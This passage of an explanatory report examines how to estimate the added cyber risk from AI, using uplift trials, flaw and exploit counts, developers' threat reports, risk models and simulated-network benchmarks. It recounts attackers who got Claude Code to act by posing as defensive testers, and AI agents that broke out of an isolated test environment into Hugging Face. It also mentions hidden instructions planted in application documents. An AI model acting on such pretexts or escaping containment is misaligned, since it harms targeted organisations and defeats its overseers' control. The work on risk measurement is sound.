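People with AI were much more likely to attack systems they had been told to leave alone. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI did so, making 505 attempts in total, while two of the 20 without AI made eight. Such attacks are a serious problem for a security company. For a criminal, they might mean more damage or a greater chance of getting caught, but the trial didn't measure whether a defender would have noticed them.

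Defenders can gain from AI too. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 58 people judged security alerts. With AI, the 34 looking for phishing raised fewer false alarms, and the 24 looking for intruders missed fewer intruders. To subtract this gain from the attackers' gain, researchers would need a trial in which both sides have AI and work against each other.

### Is code written with AI less secure?

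AI can also add risk without anyone intending harm, if programmers use it to write software with more security flaws. The early evidence is mixed. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) recounts a study by Perry and colleagues in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, while often believing it was secure. Sandoval and colleagues ran a similar trial using the programming language C and found only a small difference. Both studies tested assistants that are now several generations old.

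Most later studies count the flaws in code that AI wrote, without asking people to write the same programs. An early study of GitHub Copilot found flaws in about 40% of 1,689 programs. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a more recent figure of 45%. It also cites a study of 7,703 files on the code-sharing site GitHub, which found a detectable flaw in only about 12%. These rates differ partly because the Copilot researchers chose tasks in which dangerous mistakes are likely, whereas the files on GitHub came from ordinary projects.

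None of these figures shows how much risk AI adds. Suppose that 45% of programs written with AI have a flaw, but so do 43% of programs written without it. AI then adds only 2 percentage points to the flaw rate. If AI also lets programmers write more, however, the total can still rise a lot:

without AI: 1,000 programs × 43% = 430 flawed programs

with AI: 1,500 programs × 45% = 675 flawed programs

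AI adds 245 flawed programs, and 215 of them would exist even if its code were no worse than human code. Comparing only flaw rates would leave out those 215. But the extra programs are also useful, and a flaw does harm only if an attacker finds it before someone repairs it.

*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025), a study of code on GitHub, calls for experiments in which people and AI write the same programs. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that benchmark studies of AI code typically lack matched human code for comparison. One of the few large comparisons, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), found that AI's code was simpler than people's but had more high-severity flaws. This is evidence that AI-written code can be worse, although programmers who use AI may correct some of its mistakes before anyone runs the program.

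Records of real flaws have the opposite weakness, because they include human mistakes but don't always show how much code people and AI each wrote. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that people had introduced more than 75% of the flaws in its sample, but AI could still have the higher flaw rate. If AI had written a tenth of the code and caused a fifth of the flaws, for example, it would be introducing them at more than twice the human rate. The study also compares AI's share of new flaws with its share of repairs, which is closer to a measure of added risk. By that measure, AI did worst in the languages C# and PHP.

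*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment that could add to this evidence. Each participant fixes two flawed programs with AI and two without. Hidden tests then check whether the flaw is gone, since a repair can pass the visible tests and still leave the program open to attack.

### From uplift to added risk

Suppose a trial shows that AI raises the chance of carrying out some attack from 10% to 20%. If ten groups a year would attempt it with or without AI, the expected number of successful attacks rises from one to two. But if AI's help persuades another 20 groups to try, it rises to six:

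30 groups × 20% = 6 successes

If the ten groups use a chatbot whose developer notices half of them and alerts the police in time, the number stays at one, so AI adds nothing. The trial would have had the same result in each case. Its participants volunteered, and nobody was trying to catch them, so it can't show how many people would attempt a real attack or how many would be caught. Analysts have to estimate these numbers separately, as SaferAI does in its models.

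A trial of people with AI can also underestimate what the AI could do without them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI models alone scored 49% on a test of molecular biology, while novices using AI scored 25%. Anthropic's five runs of Mythos Preview alone had slightly fewer critical failures than the biologists who used it. Yu and colleagues let their AI agent attack the network alone. It scored 76, above the average for people with AI, but it never reached the internal network, while 13 of the 20 people with AI did.

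That was a single run with one fairly cheap model. An attacker could run an agent many times, which trials that pair one person with one AI don't account for. If an agent succeeds in 5% of attempts, 20 independent attempts give it a 64% chance of at least one success.

The AI-written answers in ordinary search engines make it harder to keep the control group free of AI. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a search page without AI answers, and Hong and colleagues blocked every AI tool they knew of on the laboratory's network and devices. Four of the 76 people in Hong's control group still reported using AI occasionally, though excluding them didn't change the conclusions. More cheating would make the measured effect of AI too small. For example, if AI raised success from 10% to 20% and a fifth of the control group secretly used it, the control group's success rate would be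 12%, and the measured gain would be 8 percentage points instead of 10.

Successfully blocking AI creates a different problem, because hardly anyone outside the trial still searches the internet without it. The trial then measures uplift over a world without generative AI, and the uplift over today's search engines is probably smaller. People may also have come to depend on AI. In a survey by Yu and colleagues, 159 of 167 people with penetration testing experience had used AI for that work in the past year. Those who had to work without it in an experiment may have done worse than they would have if AI had never existed and they had kept practising other methods. In that case, the trial overstates uplift even over a world without AI.

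The AI is often out of date by the time the results appear. Basque and colleagues published their study in February 2026, but *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025) lists the study's default model as GPT-4o, which was already available in May 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during Hong and colleagues' trial. The researchers gave participants both, so the result reflects a mixture of models. The result came out in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

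Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials, and saving new trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is worryingly high. This would be much faster, but there are few trials to fit the formula to, and their results are noisy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, has ratios of both 2.1 and 1.5. Each kind of task would also need its own formula, because models that did very well on biology benchmarks in 2025 made little measurable difference to how many novices finished the laboratory work.

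## What do recorded attacks and defences show about AI's net effect?

In an uplift trial, usually only one side has AI. Outside the trial, attackers and defenders both have it, so a full comparison has to subtract the harm AI prevents from the harm it causes. Records of real attacks reflect both effects, but nobody has records from a world without AI to compare them with.

### Gross and net added risk

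Gross added risk is the harm AI adds if attackers have it while defences stay as they would be without it. Net added risk is the harm AI adds when attackers and defenders both have it. SaferAI's researchers held defences constant, so their estimates are of gross added risk.

The two can have opposite signs. Suppose that AI leads to more attacks and makes each more likely to succeed, but that defenders' AI then halves the chance of success:

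no AI: 1,000 attacks × 10% × $100,000 = $10 million

AI for attackers only: 1,400 attacks × 12% × $100,000 = $16.8 million

AI for both sides: 1,400 attacks × 6% × $100,000 = $8.4 million

The gross added risk is $6.8 million, but the net added risk is minus $1.6 million.

Measuring the two effects separately and subtracting can give the wrong answer, because defenders' AI prevents more harm when attackers' AI increases the number of attacks. Against attackers without AI, defenders' AI cuts an attack's chance of success from 10% to 5%, which prevents $5 million of harm. Subtracting that from the $6.8 million of harm that attackers' AI adds suggests that AI adds $1.8 million overall. But when attackers also have AI, defenders' AI prevents $8.4 million, so AI reduces harm by $1.6 million overall.

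Attackers' access to AI can still add harm when the net figure is negative. If only the defenders had AI, the harm would be $5 million instead of $8.4 million. The average can also hide increased risk for some targets. If two-thirds of the attacks are on large companies and succeed 2% of the time, while the rest are on small companies and succeed 14% of the time, the overall success rate is still 6%, but the small companies are worse off than they were without AI.

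### Past data as a stand-in for the missing world

The simplest way to use past data is to compare the years before and after AI tools spread. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found rises of 135% in social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker) and 260% in voice phishing since people began using ChatGPT. Those rises equal AI's effect only if both crimes would have stayed level without AI.

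An analyst can avoid that assumption by extending an earlier trend, but must then choose which one. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* fits a model to the number of software flaws published each month since 2017. It finds that growth sped up in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT was released. An analyst who extended the slower trend from before that date would wrongly attribute the acceleration to AI.

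A forecast can also serve as the baseline. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes one for the yearly number of flaws. By mid-2026 the count was running more than 46% above the original forecast, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), and FIRST's forecasters by then expected about 66,000 for the year. They attributed the rise partly to AI and partly to changes in reporting. The count passed 100,000 in November, so even that forecast, which allowed for AI, was far too low.

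Another method compares targets that AI affects with targets that it doesn't. Suppose phishing losses rise by 60% in a country whose language few foreign fraudsters could write before AI, and by 25% in an English-speaking country, where fluent phishing messages were always easy to produce. If losses would otherwise have grown equally fast in both, AI's language abilities added 35 percentage points to the rise in the first country. The comparison cancels out cheaper phishing kits and anything else that affected both countries equally. It also cancels out any help that AI gave fraudsters in both, so AI's total effect could be larger.

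With any of these methods, researchers can mistake the effect of another change for an effect of AI. Better detection and new legal duties to report attacks both increase the number of recorded attacks, even if the real number stays the same. New criminal markets bring in attackers who need no AI, while a police raid on such a market can hide a rise that AI caused. Wars can also change the number of attacks. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT appeared, so a comparison of attacks in 2021 and 2023 would mix the effects of the war with those of ChatGPT.

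### The surge in recorded flaws in 2026

Software flaws have a better public record than attacks. Most publicly reported flaws get a number in a catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). VulnCheck, an American company that sells data on flaws, keeps a list of those attackers are known to have exploited. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker counted 48,150 in the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws had grown by 1,363 in 2026, equal to about 1.4% of the number of new flaws.

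The share of recorded flaws that were exploited was higher in 2025 than in 2026, so the number of exploited flaws grew more slowly than the number of recorded flaws. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list in 2025, which is 1.8% of that year's total (VulnCheck, 2026). The number of exploited flaws therefore rose by 54%, with almost seven weeks of 2026 still to go, while the number of recorded flaws rose by 108%. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the share fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026.

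The share of recorded flaws that are exploited can fall even if attackers carry on as before, because the number of recorded flaws rises when researchers search harder. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, shows the counts of recorded and exploited flaws side by side but never as a ratio. One reason it gives is that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises only the count of recorded flaws.

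It's also unclear how much of the surge comes from AI. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing", but this is his expert judgement, not a count. By the middle of the year, Garrity could trace only 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery, although the catalogue had grown by about 35,000 since January. The true number is probably much higher, because researchers don't have to say how they found a flaw.

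Some of the increase comes from old records that GitHub and VulnCheck have added to the catalogue, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026) notes that the number of people reporting flaws on GitHub also more than doubled in early 2026. AI may be the reason these newcomers can find flaws at all. If so, correcting for the growth in their numbers would remove part of the effect that the analyst is trying to measure.

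Exploited flaws are closer to harm, and their number grew slowly at first. VulnCheck listed 495 in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. The November figure of 1,363 implies another 868 in the next four and a half months, more than twice the earlier monthly rate. Attackers may have become much more active, but a change in how VulnCheck finds or lists cases could also explain the increase.

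Google's analysts also recorded an increase, from 127 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in all of 2025 to 141 between January and August 2026 (Greig 2026, *Google*). The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. The analysts attribute this to attackers quickly exploiting serious flaws that were already public, rather than to a surge in attacks on unknown ones.

Changes in reporting also affect lists of exploited flaws. Garrity links much of the lists' growth since 2024 to companies that protect WordPress, a program for running websites. These companies began to register many more flaws in WordPress plug-ins.

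Attackers may not be working faster, even though the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on VulnCheck's list fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. When the number of published flaws grows quickly, a larger share of them are recent. If attackers picked flaws at random, their picks would therefore be more recent on average, and the median would fall.

Garrity also compared flaws found with AI to the rest, and found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall rate. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%, and attackers may have had less time to exploit the newest flaws. Flaws exploited at equal rates could still cause different amounts of harm. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the AI-discovered flaws in Google's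 study let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine remotely.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

A newly found flaw is a benefit to defenders only once someone repairs it and users install the repair. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos models so that they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes a running count. On 2 November, the dashboard of Anthropic (2026) showed these totals:

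| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by them | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

In May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, or 6%, according to Openwall (2026). Five months later they had patched about 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a patch had risen from 1,499 to 4,458.

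VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts far fewer fixes, 217, because it includes only the individual entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. It also questions the quality of some reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to decide on the other nine. Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*.

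The ledger also gives some indication of what would have happened without Anthropic's search. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November, and believes other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. If so, defenders would have learned of some of these flaws without Anthropic, though perhaps not without AI. Attackers could find them the same way.

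Publishing a repair can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to locate the flaw. Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to do this faster. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance of discovering some flaw on their own, and would then break into 1,000 companies before anyone noticed. The expected number of break-ins is 20. If AI finds the flaw first and the maintainer publishes a repair, attackers might have a 50% chance of working out how to exploit it. The expected number of break-ins falls to 15 if 30 companies are still unprotected by then, but rises to 50 if 100 are. Whether the discovery reduces or increases harm can therefore depend on how quickly companies install the repair.

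### What developers' threat reports show

Catalogues of flaws contain little information about how attackers used AI. Developers can see some of this use in their users' conversations, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on the misuse they find.

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The attackers told the model it was carrying out defensive tests for a security company. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. A small number of the attacks succeeded. The model also made mistakes, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret.

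These are observations, although outsiders have only Anthropic's account of them. Anthropic also said that human hackers could not have matched the AI's speed. This claim about what would have happened without AI is plausible, but it concerns speed, not harm. States employ professional hackers, and this group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, so its staff might have managed some of the attacks by hand. If they could have attacked 10 of the 30 organisations in the same period, AI added 20 attempts. If they could have attacked all 30, AI only saved them work. The figure of 80% to 90% fits either case, because it measures AI's share of the labour.

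OpenAI's October 2025 threat report concluded that attackers were adding AI to their old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from the company's models. The added risk could still be large, since a fraudster who works twice as fast can reach twice as many victims.

In November 2025, Google described malicious programs that query a language model while they run, including one that Russian state hackers had used against Ukraine. Getting commands from a model during an attack is a new technique, but a programmer may have been able to write the same commands in advance.

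It is occasionally easier to describe what would have happened without AI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it had meant to keep inside an isolated test environment had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Carrier Management (2026) repeats an estimate that the break-in took hours and would probably have taken a human weeks. The time saved hardly matters here, because nobody at OpenAI had set out to attack Hugging Face, so this break-in would not have happened without the agents.

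Threat reports can't show how common such cases are. They cover only the users that a developer caught, so the number of reported cases can rise because detection improved. They also miss most attackers who run an open model on their own machines.

Claims about defence need the same scrutiny. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal took over a customer's email account. The whole $1.5 million counts as harm prevented only if the bank's other checks would have missed the fraud and the bank could not have recovered any of the money.

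### Who gains more, and when

In 2025, Guo and colleagues divided attacks and defences into steps and rated AI's role in each, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale use in the real world. They found large-scale use in attacks on people, such as phishing and voice fraud, while most AI-driven attacks on software had appeared only in research. Defenders were using AI to detect attacks, but it had no demonstrated effect on repairing flaws. They concluded that attackers would probably gain more in the short term, but that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if they coordinated.

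The ratings are weak evidence about net added risk because they measure how widely each side uses AI, not how much harm it causes or prevents. The paper's other argument for a short-term advantage to attackers is more convincing. An attacker who fails can usually try again, but a defender has to get a repair right and then install it on every machine that needs it.

AI has since become much better at finding flaws. Models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Some companies have fixed flaws that AI found, and a recent release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual.

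However, repair is still slower than discovery. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to patch six serious flaws. The models rarely produced a complete repair that left the rest of the program unchanged, and some of their patches passed the tests without removing the underlying flaw. Stronger models have appeared since, but users still have to install the patches. Tenable (2026) reports that the median time to do so rose from 32 to 43 days in Verizon's 2026 survey. Operators of power grids and hospitals may take longer still. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) note that these operators depend on old equipment, have to keep it running continuously and get few opportunities to test changes.

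This supports the prediction that attackers gain first, but doesn't show that AI has increased total harm. Garrity concluded in July that giving defenders more advanced models would probably help them more than it helped attackers. The sharp rise in exploited flaws since then makes that less certain. But counts of exploited flaws don't measure total harm, because attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

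The answer may also depend on the period an analyst chooses. Suppose that a new model immediately helps attackers do an extra $30 million of damage a year, while defenders take time to benefit:

| Year after release | Harm AI adds | Harm AI prevents | Net added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| 2 | $30 million | $30 million | $0 |
| 3 | $30 million | $50 million | −$20 million |

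The model adds no net harm over the three years, but an analyst who looked only at the first year would find $20 million of net harm. Giving defenders early access, as Guo and colleagues recommend and Project Glasswing does, could bring the savings sooner for organisations that can act on what they find.

Frequent releases make the delay more costly. If a model like this arrived every year, and each model's effects lasted three years, AI would add a net $20 million in losses in each of the first two years. From the third year on, the savings from older models would cancel out the damage from the newest one, but defenders would never recover the $40 million already lost.

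## How can an estimate of added risk be checked?

Nobody can compare an estimate of added risk directly with the truth, because the estimate is the difference between a world with AI and a world without it, and even perfect records cover only the first. Suppose a model predicts losses of $20 million a year without AI and $36 million with it, which puts the added losses at $16 million. Even if investigators later record losses of exactly $36 million, that estimate could still be wrong. Losses without AI might have been $30 million, in which case AI added only $6 million.

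Analysts can still look for mistakes in an estimate, and several kinds of mistake show up without any knowledge of the missing world.

### Which inputs drive the answer

A sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's result changes when its inputs change. If AI raises losses from cybercrime by 10%, and losses without AI are between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, AI adds between $10 billion and $100 billion a year. If the increase could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the range widens to between $5 billion and $200 billion. Losses without AI are uncertain by a factor of 10 and the percentage increase by a factor of 4, so better data on existing losses would narrow the range more than a better estimate of AI's effect.

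Sometimes a conclusion survives even though the number behind it is very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion a year, on the assumption that AI does nothing for defenders. They then relaxed that assumption for common, low-skill crimes such as phishing, where they think defenders' AI is most mature:

| Share of the added harm from low-skill crime that defenders' AI cancels | Total added harm per year |
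|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| All | $18.3 billion |

The last figure is still far above the $1 billion reference point. The result for vetted customers, $0.32 billion, is more fragile. It would pass $1 billion if the assumed multipliers for vetting were a little over three times too low. If the baseline were also $1 trillion, multipliers about 1.6 times too low would be enough.

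An estimate can depend heavily on a few test runs. In the same exercise, about $18 billion of the total comes from attacks on large companies, and that figure is based on Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 attempts on a simulated network. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 26% to 88%, which would put the contribution between $8 billion and $26 billion. In an earlier evaluation the model succeeded 3 times out of 10, which would give $9 billion.

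In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI's researchers examined how much the uncertainty in their scenarios' total risk would shrink if they knew one of the four numbers behind it exactly. They report that no single number explained most of the uncertainty. For instance, much of it would remain even if they knew exactly how many ransomware gangs there were.

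A sensitivity analysis tests only the inputs in the model, over ranges the analyst chooses. SaferAI's model has no input for defenders' AI, so varying its inputs would not show how much defenders' AI affects the risk.

### Human experts and simulated ones

Another check is to give the same questions to different estimators. SaferAI gave the same questions about ransomware attacks on smaller companies to nine human experts and to a language model playing five security specialists.

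The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of passing each stage of an attack were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. They often gave lower figures than the humans, by up to 70%, for quantities such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack. These gaps multiply, so if the simulated experts' figures for gangs, attempts and damage were each half of the humans', their estimate of the harm would be one-eighth as large. In the study, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

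The close match on probabilities is probably less impressive than it looks. Both groups knew the baseline values, and a probability that starts at 60% can't even double, whereas the number of gangs has no fixed upper limit.

The human experts also disagreed with each other about quantities, and they disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The average of their combined estimates of total risk was higher than the middle half of the values, so a minority of very high values had a large effect on it. Reporting only the average would hide this.

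The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' judgement. For some experts, distance from the average and width of range were closely correlated (0.8), but for others they were barely correlated (0.08). An expert who is far from the average and gives a narrow range may still be right, since the group as a whole could be far from the truth.

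Some answers are suspicious regardless of the true risk. One human expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline, which the expert seems to have overlooked. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less help from a more capable AI, even though the researchers had told them that it could do everything the weaker one could.

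The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did, but they were all the same language model given descriptions of different experts. Five similar answers from one model are much weaker evidence than five from people who answered separately. The researchers think the results for the other eight scenarios, which relied on simulated experts alone, may be too low.

### Predictions and what happened next

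Later results can sometimes show whose estimates were right. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, people without AI completed the core tasks only about a third as often as the researchers had assumed when planning it. An analyst who had used the planning figures in a risk model would have set the baseline too high and credited AI with 21 percentage points of uplift that did not appear in the trial.

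Recent forecasts of what AI models can do have erred in the other direction, by being too low. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone, measured by the time human experts need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and then two new models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over a year, tasks become 2.8 times as long if their length doubles every 8 months, and 5.9 times as long if it doubles every 4.7 months. A risk model that used the older trend would have been badly out of date within months.

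Analysts should probably check forecasts of ability separately from forecasts of uplift, because a model can improve faster than expected and still help novices with practical work less than expected.

SaferAI's estimates for an AI that solves every task in Cybench and BountyBench can now be partly tested, because the best models solve nearly all the tasks in Cybench. The best BountyBench result that Anterola and colleagues list is still 5 of 47 tasks, so the predictions based on BountyBench, such as the number of gangs, are about an AI that doesn't exist by that measure.

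Even when a prediction is ready for testing, the predicted effect may be too small to see in the records. In the simulated experts' estimates, even the most capable AI would raise a victim's recovery costs by only 17%. That increase would be very hard to detect because such costs can fall by almost half in a single year.

The predictions also depend on SaferAI's assumptions about attackers and defences. If losses turn out lower than predicted, the experts may have overestimated AI's effect, attackers may have been slow to adopt it, or defenders may have improved. It helps to test the parts separately (the number of active gangs, the share of victims who pay, the average ransom), because errors in different parts can cancel out in the total. It also helps to write down in advance which observations would count against the estimate.

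### How quickly the tests wear out

A risk model that relies on benchmark scores stops working once AI models master the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, and by October Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 55%. The best models had reached 93% by mid-2026, so a much more dangerous model could score at most 7 points higher, and the estimated risk would barely change. Anterola and colleagues dropped Cybench for this reason.

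The Last Ones is AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. AISI then built harder networks. By 1 December, two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest, Zero Energy, in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

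| Test network | Model | Runs in which it took over the network |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, which has a weak path for models to find, Zero Energy has no deliberate way in. AISI's chief executive said he had expected it to hold for much longer.

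The success rate on Zero Energy jumped from 0% to 100% between one OpenAI model and the next, so it quickly stopped being a useful measure and can't distinguish the two Astra models. They still differ in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At those prices, $10,000 would pay for about 23 runs with the older model or 59 with the newer one. A risk model should include that difference in the number of attempts, even if the chance of success is the same.

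Scores also depend on how much computing power the testers allow. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models kept doing better on simulated attacks as they were given more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails with little computing power may therefore succeed with more. Anterola and colleagues want testers to fix the amount of computing power and the number of attempts before they see any results.

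Harder tests still exist, such as the challenges on real software and hardware described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human difficulty labels are an imperfect guide to how hard a challenge will be for an AI.

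### What a simulated network leaves out

A test can be a poor indicator of risk even if it leaves plenty of room for better scores. The Last Ones had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, but nobody was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a criminal could do with the public version.

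Testing an AI on a network without defenders could greatly overstate its chance of success. Suppose an AI can always complete a 32-step attack if left alone, and a security team has a 5% chance of noticing it at each step. Its chance of finishing unnoticed is then 0.95³², or about 19%. But an attacker caught at one company can try another, and many small companies have no security team. A perfect score on an unwatched network is therefore a better guide to the danger for small companies than for banks.

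Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) conclude in the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests now probably need active defenders, because AI has become too capable for simpler tests. They warn that tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. The same AI would look more dangerous against a weak security team.

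These tests also lack a control group, so they don't show what the AI's users could have done without it. If a state's hackers could already take over Zero Energy by hand, the AI would let them carry out such attacks faster and in greater numbers, but it wouldn't give them a new ability. An amateur would gain a major new ability.

### Looking for an effect where there should be none

Epidemiologists use negative controls to test whether a method finds effects that aren't real. They apply the method to an outcome that the supposed cause can't influence. If it still finds an effect, something else is producing that effect.

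For AI, the outcome could be a crime that AI can't assist, such as stealing bank cards from letterboxes. Suppose that after chatbots appear, yearly complaints about phishing rise from 10,000 to 15,000, and an analyst attributes all 5,000 extra complaints to AI. Over the same period, complaints about cards stolen from letterboxes rise from 2,000 to 2,400, or 20%. Something other than AI caused that rise, perhaps a simpler police website for reporting fraud. If the website raised both kinds of complaint by 20%, there would have been 12,000 phishing complaints without AI, so AI added 3,000.

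The control has to share the suspected source of error. Murder would be a poor control, because a new website for reporting fraud wouldn't change the number of recorded murders. The control also has to be free of AI's indirect effects. If thieves stop stealing letters because AI has made online fraud more profitable, letterbox theft will fall and the comparison will exaggerate AI's effect on phishing.

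A false starting date can also serve as a control. An analyst who finds that attacks sped up after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can repeat the calculation with an earlier date, such as November 2020. A similar jump at that date would suggest that the analyst is mistaking ordinary changes for effects of AI. This mistake could happen with published software flaws, whose growth sped up in October 2022, a month too early for ChatGPT to be the cause.

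In an uplift trial, researchers can test both groups before anyone receives the AI. A large difference would show that the groups weren't comparable. Finding no large difference is only mildly reassuring, because the test can reveal only errors that affect its results.

### Comparing two systems when neither's risk is known

Sometimes an analyst can't measure the risk with AI or without it, even though one of those situations exists and can be examined. MARIA, a framework by Chen and colleagues for organisations replacing an existing process with AI, is an attempt to compare the two anyway. Chen and colleagues list four reasons why the right answers may be missing. The answers may be unknowable, such as what a jailed defendant would have done on bail. They may also arrive years later, cost too much to establish, or depend on records that an organisation won't collect or share.

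MARIA replaces the missing answers with three kinds of comparison:

- **Predictability:** does each system give the same output when someone repeats or rewords the input?
- **Capability:** how does each do on benchmarks, speed, cost and agreement with human reviewers?
- **Interaction dominance:** which one wins when the two compete in simple games with automatic scoring, such as trying to change each other's stated beliefs?

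An analyst can rank one system above another only if the first is at least as good on every measure the analyst chose and better on at least one. Otherwise the analyst has to call the two systems incomparable and say what further evidence would show which is better.

Chen and colleagues tried part of the method on an organisation that has two people score each application and brings in a third if the scores are too far apart. They considered replacing one of the two with a language model. Both the humans and the AI gave stable scores when they repeated the scoring, but the AI was slightly more sensitive to rewording. The AI also agreed with human reviewers less than the humans agreed with each other, which changed how often a third reviewer was needed.

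These results show that the process would change, but not whether it would become riskier. A reviewer could be consistent and still approve every fraudulent application. Lower agreement with humans suggests more risk only if the humans are usually right, and Chen and colleagues assume that the existing process has a tolerable level of risk. They also assume that the AI adds no new kind of risk large enough to overwhelm existing safeguards, although they note that applicants could hide instructions to the AI in their documents.

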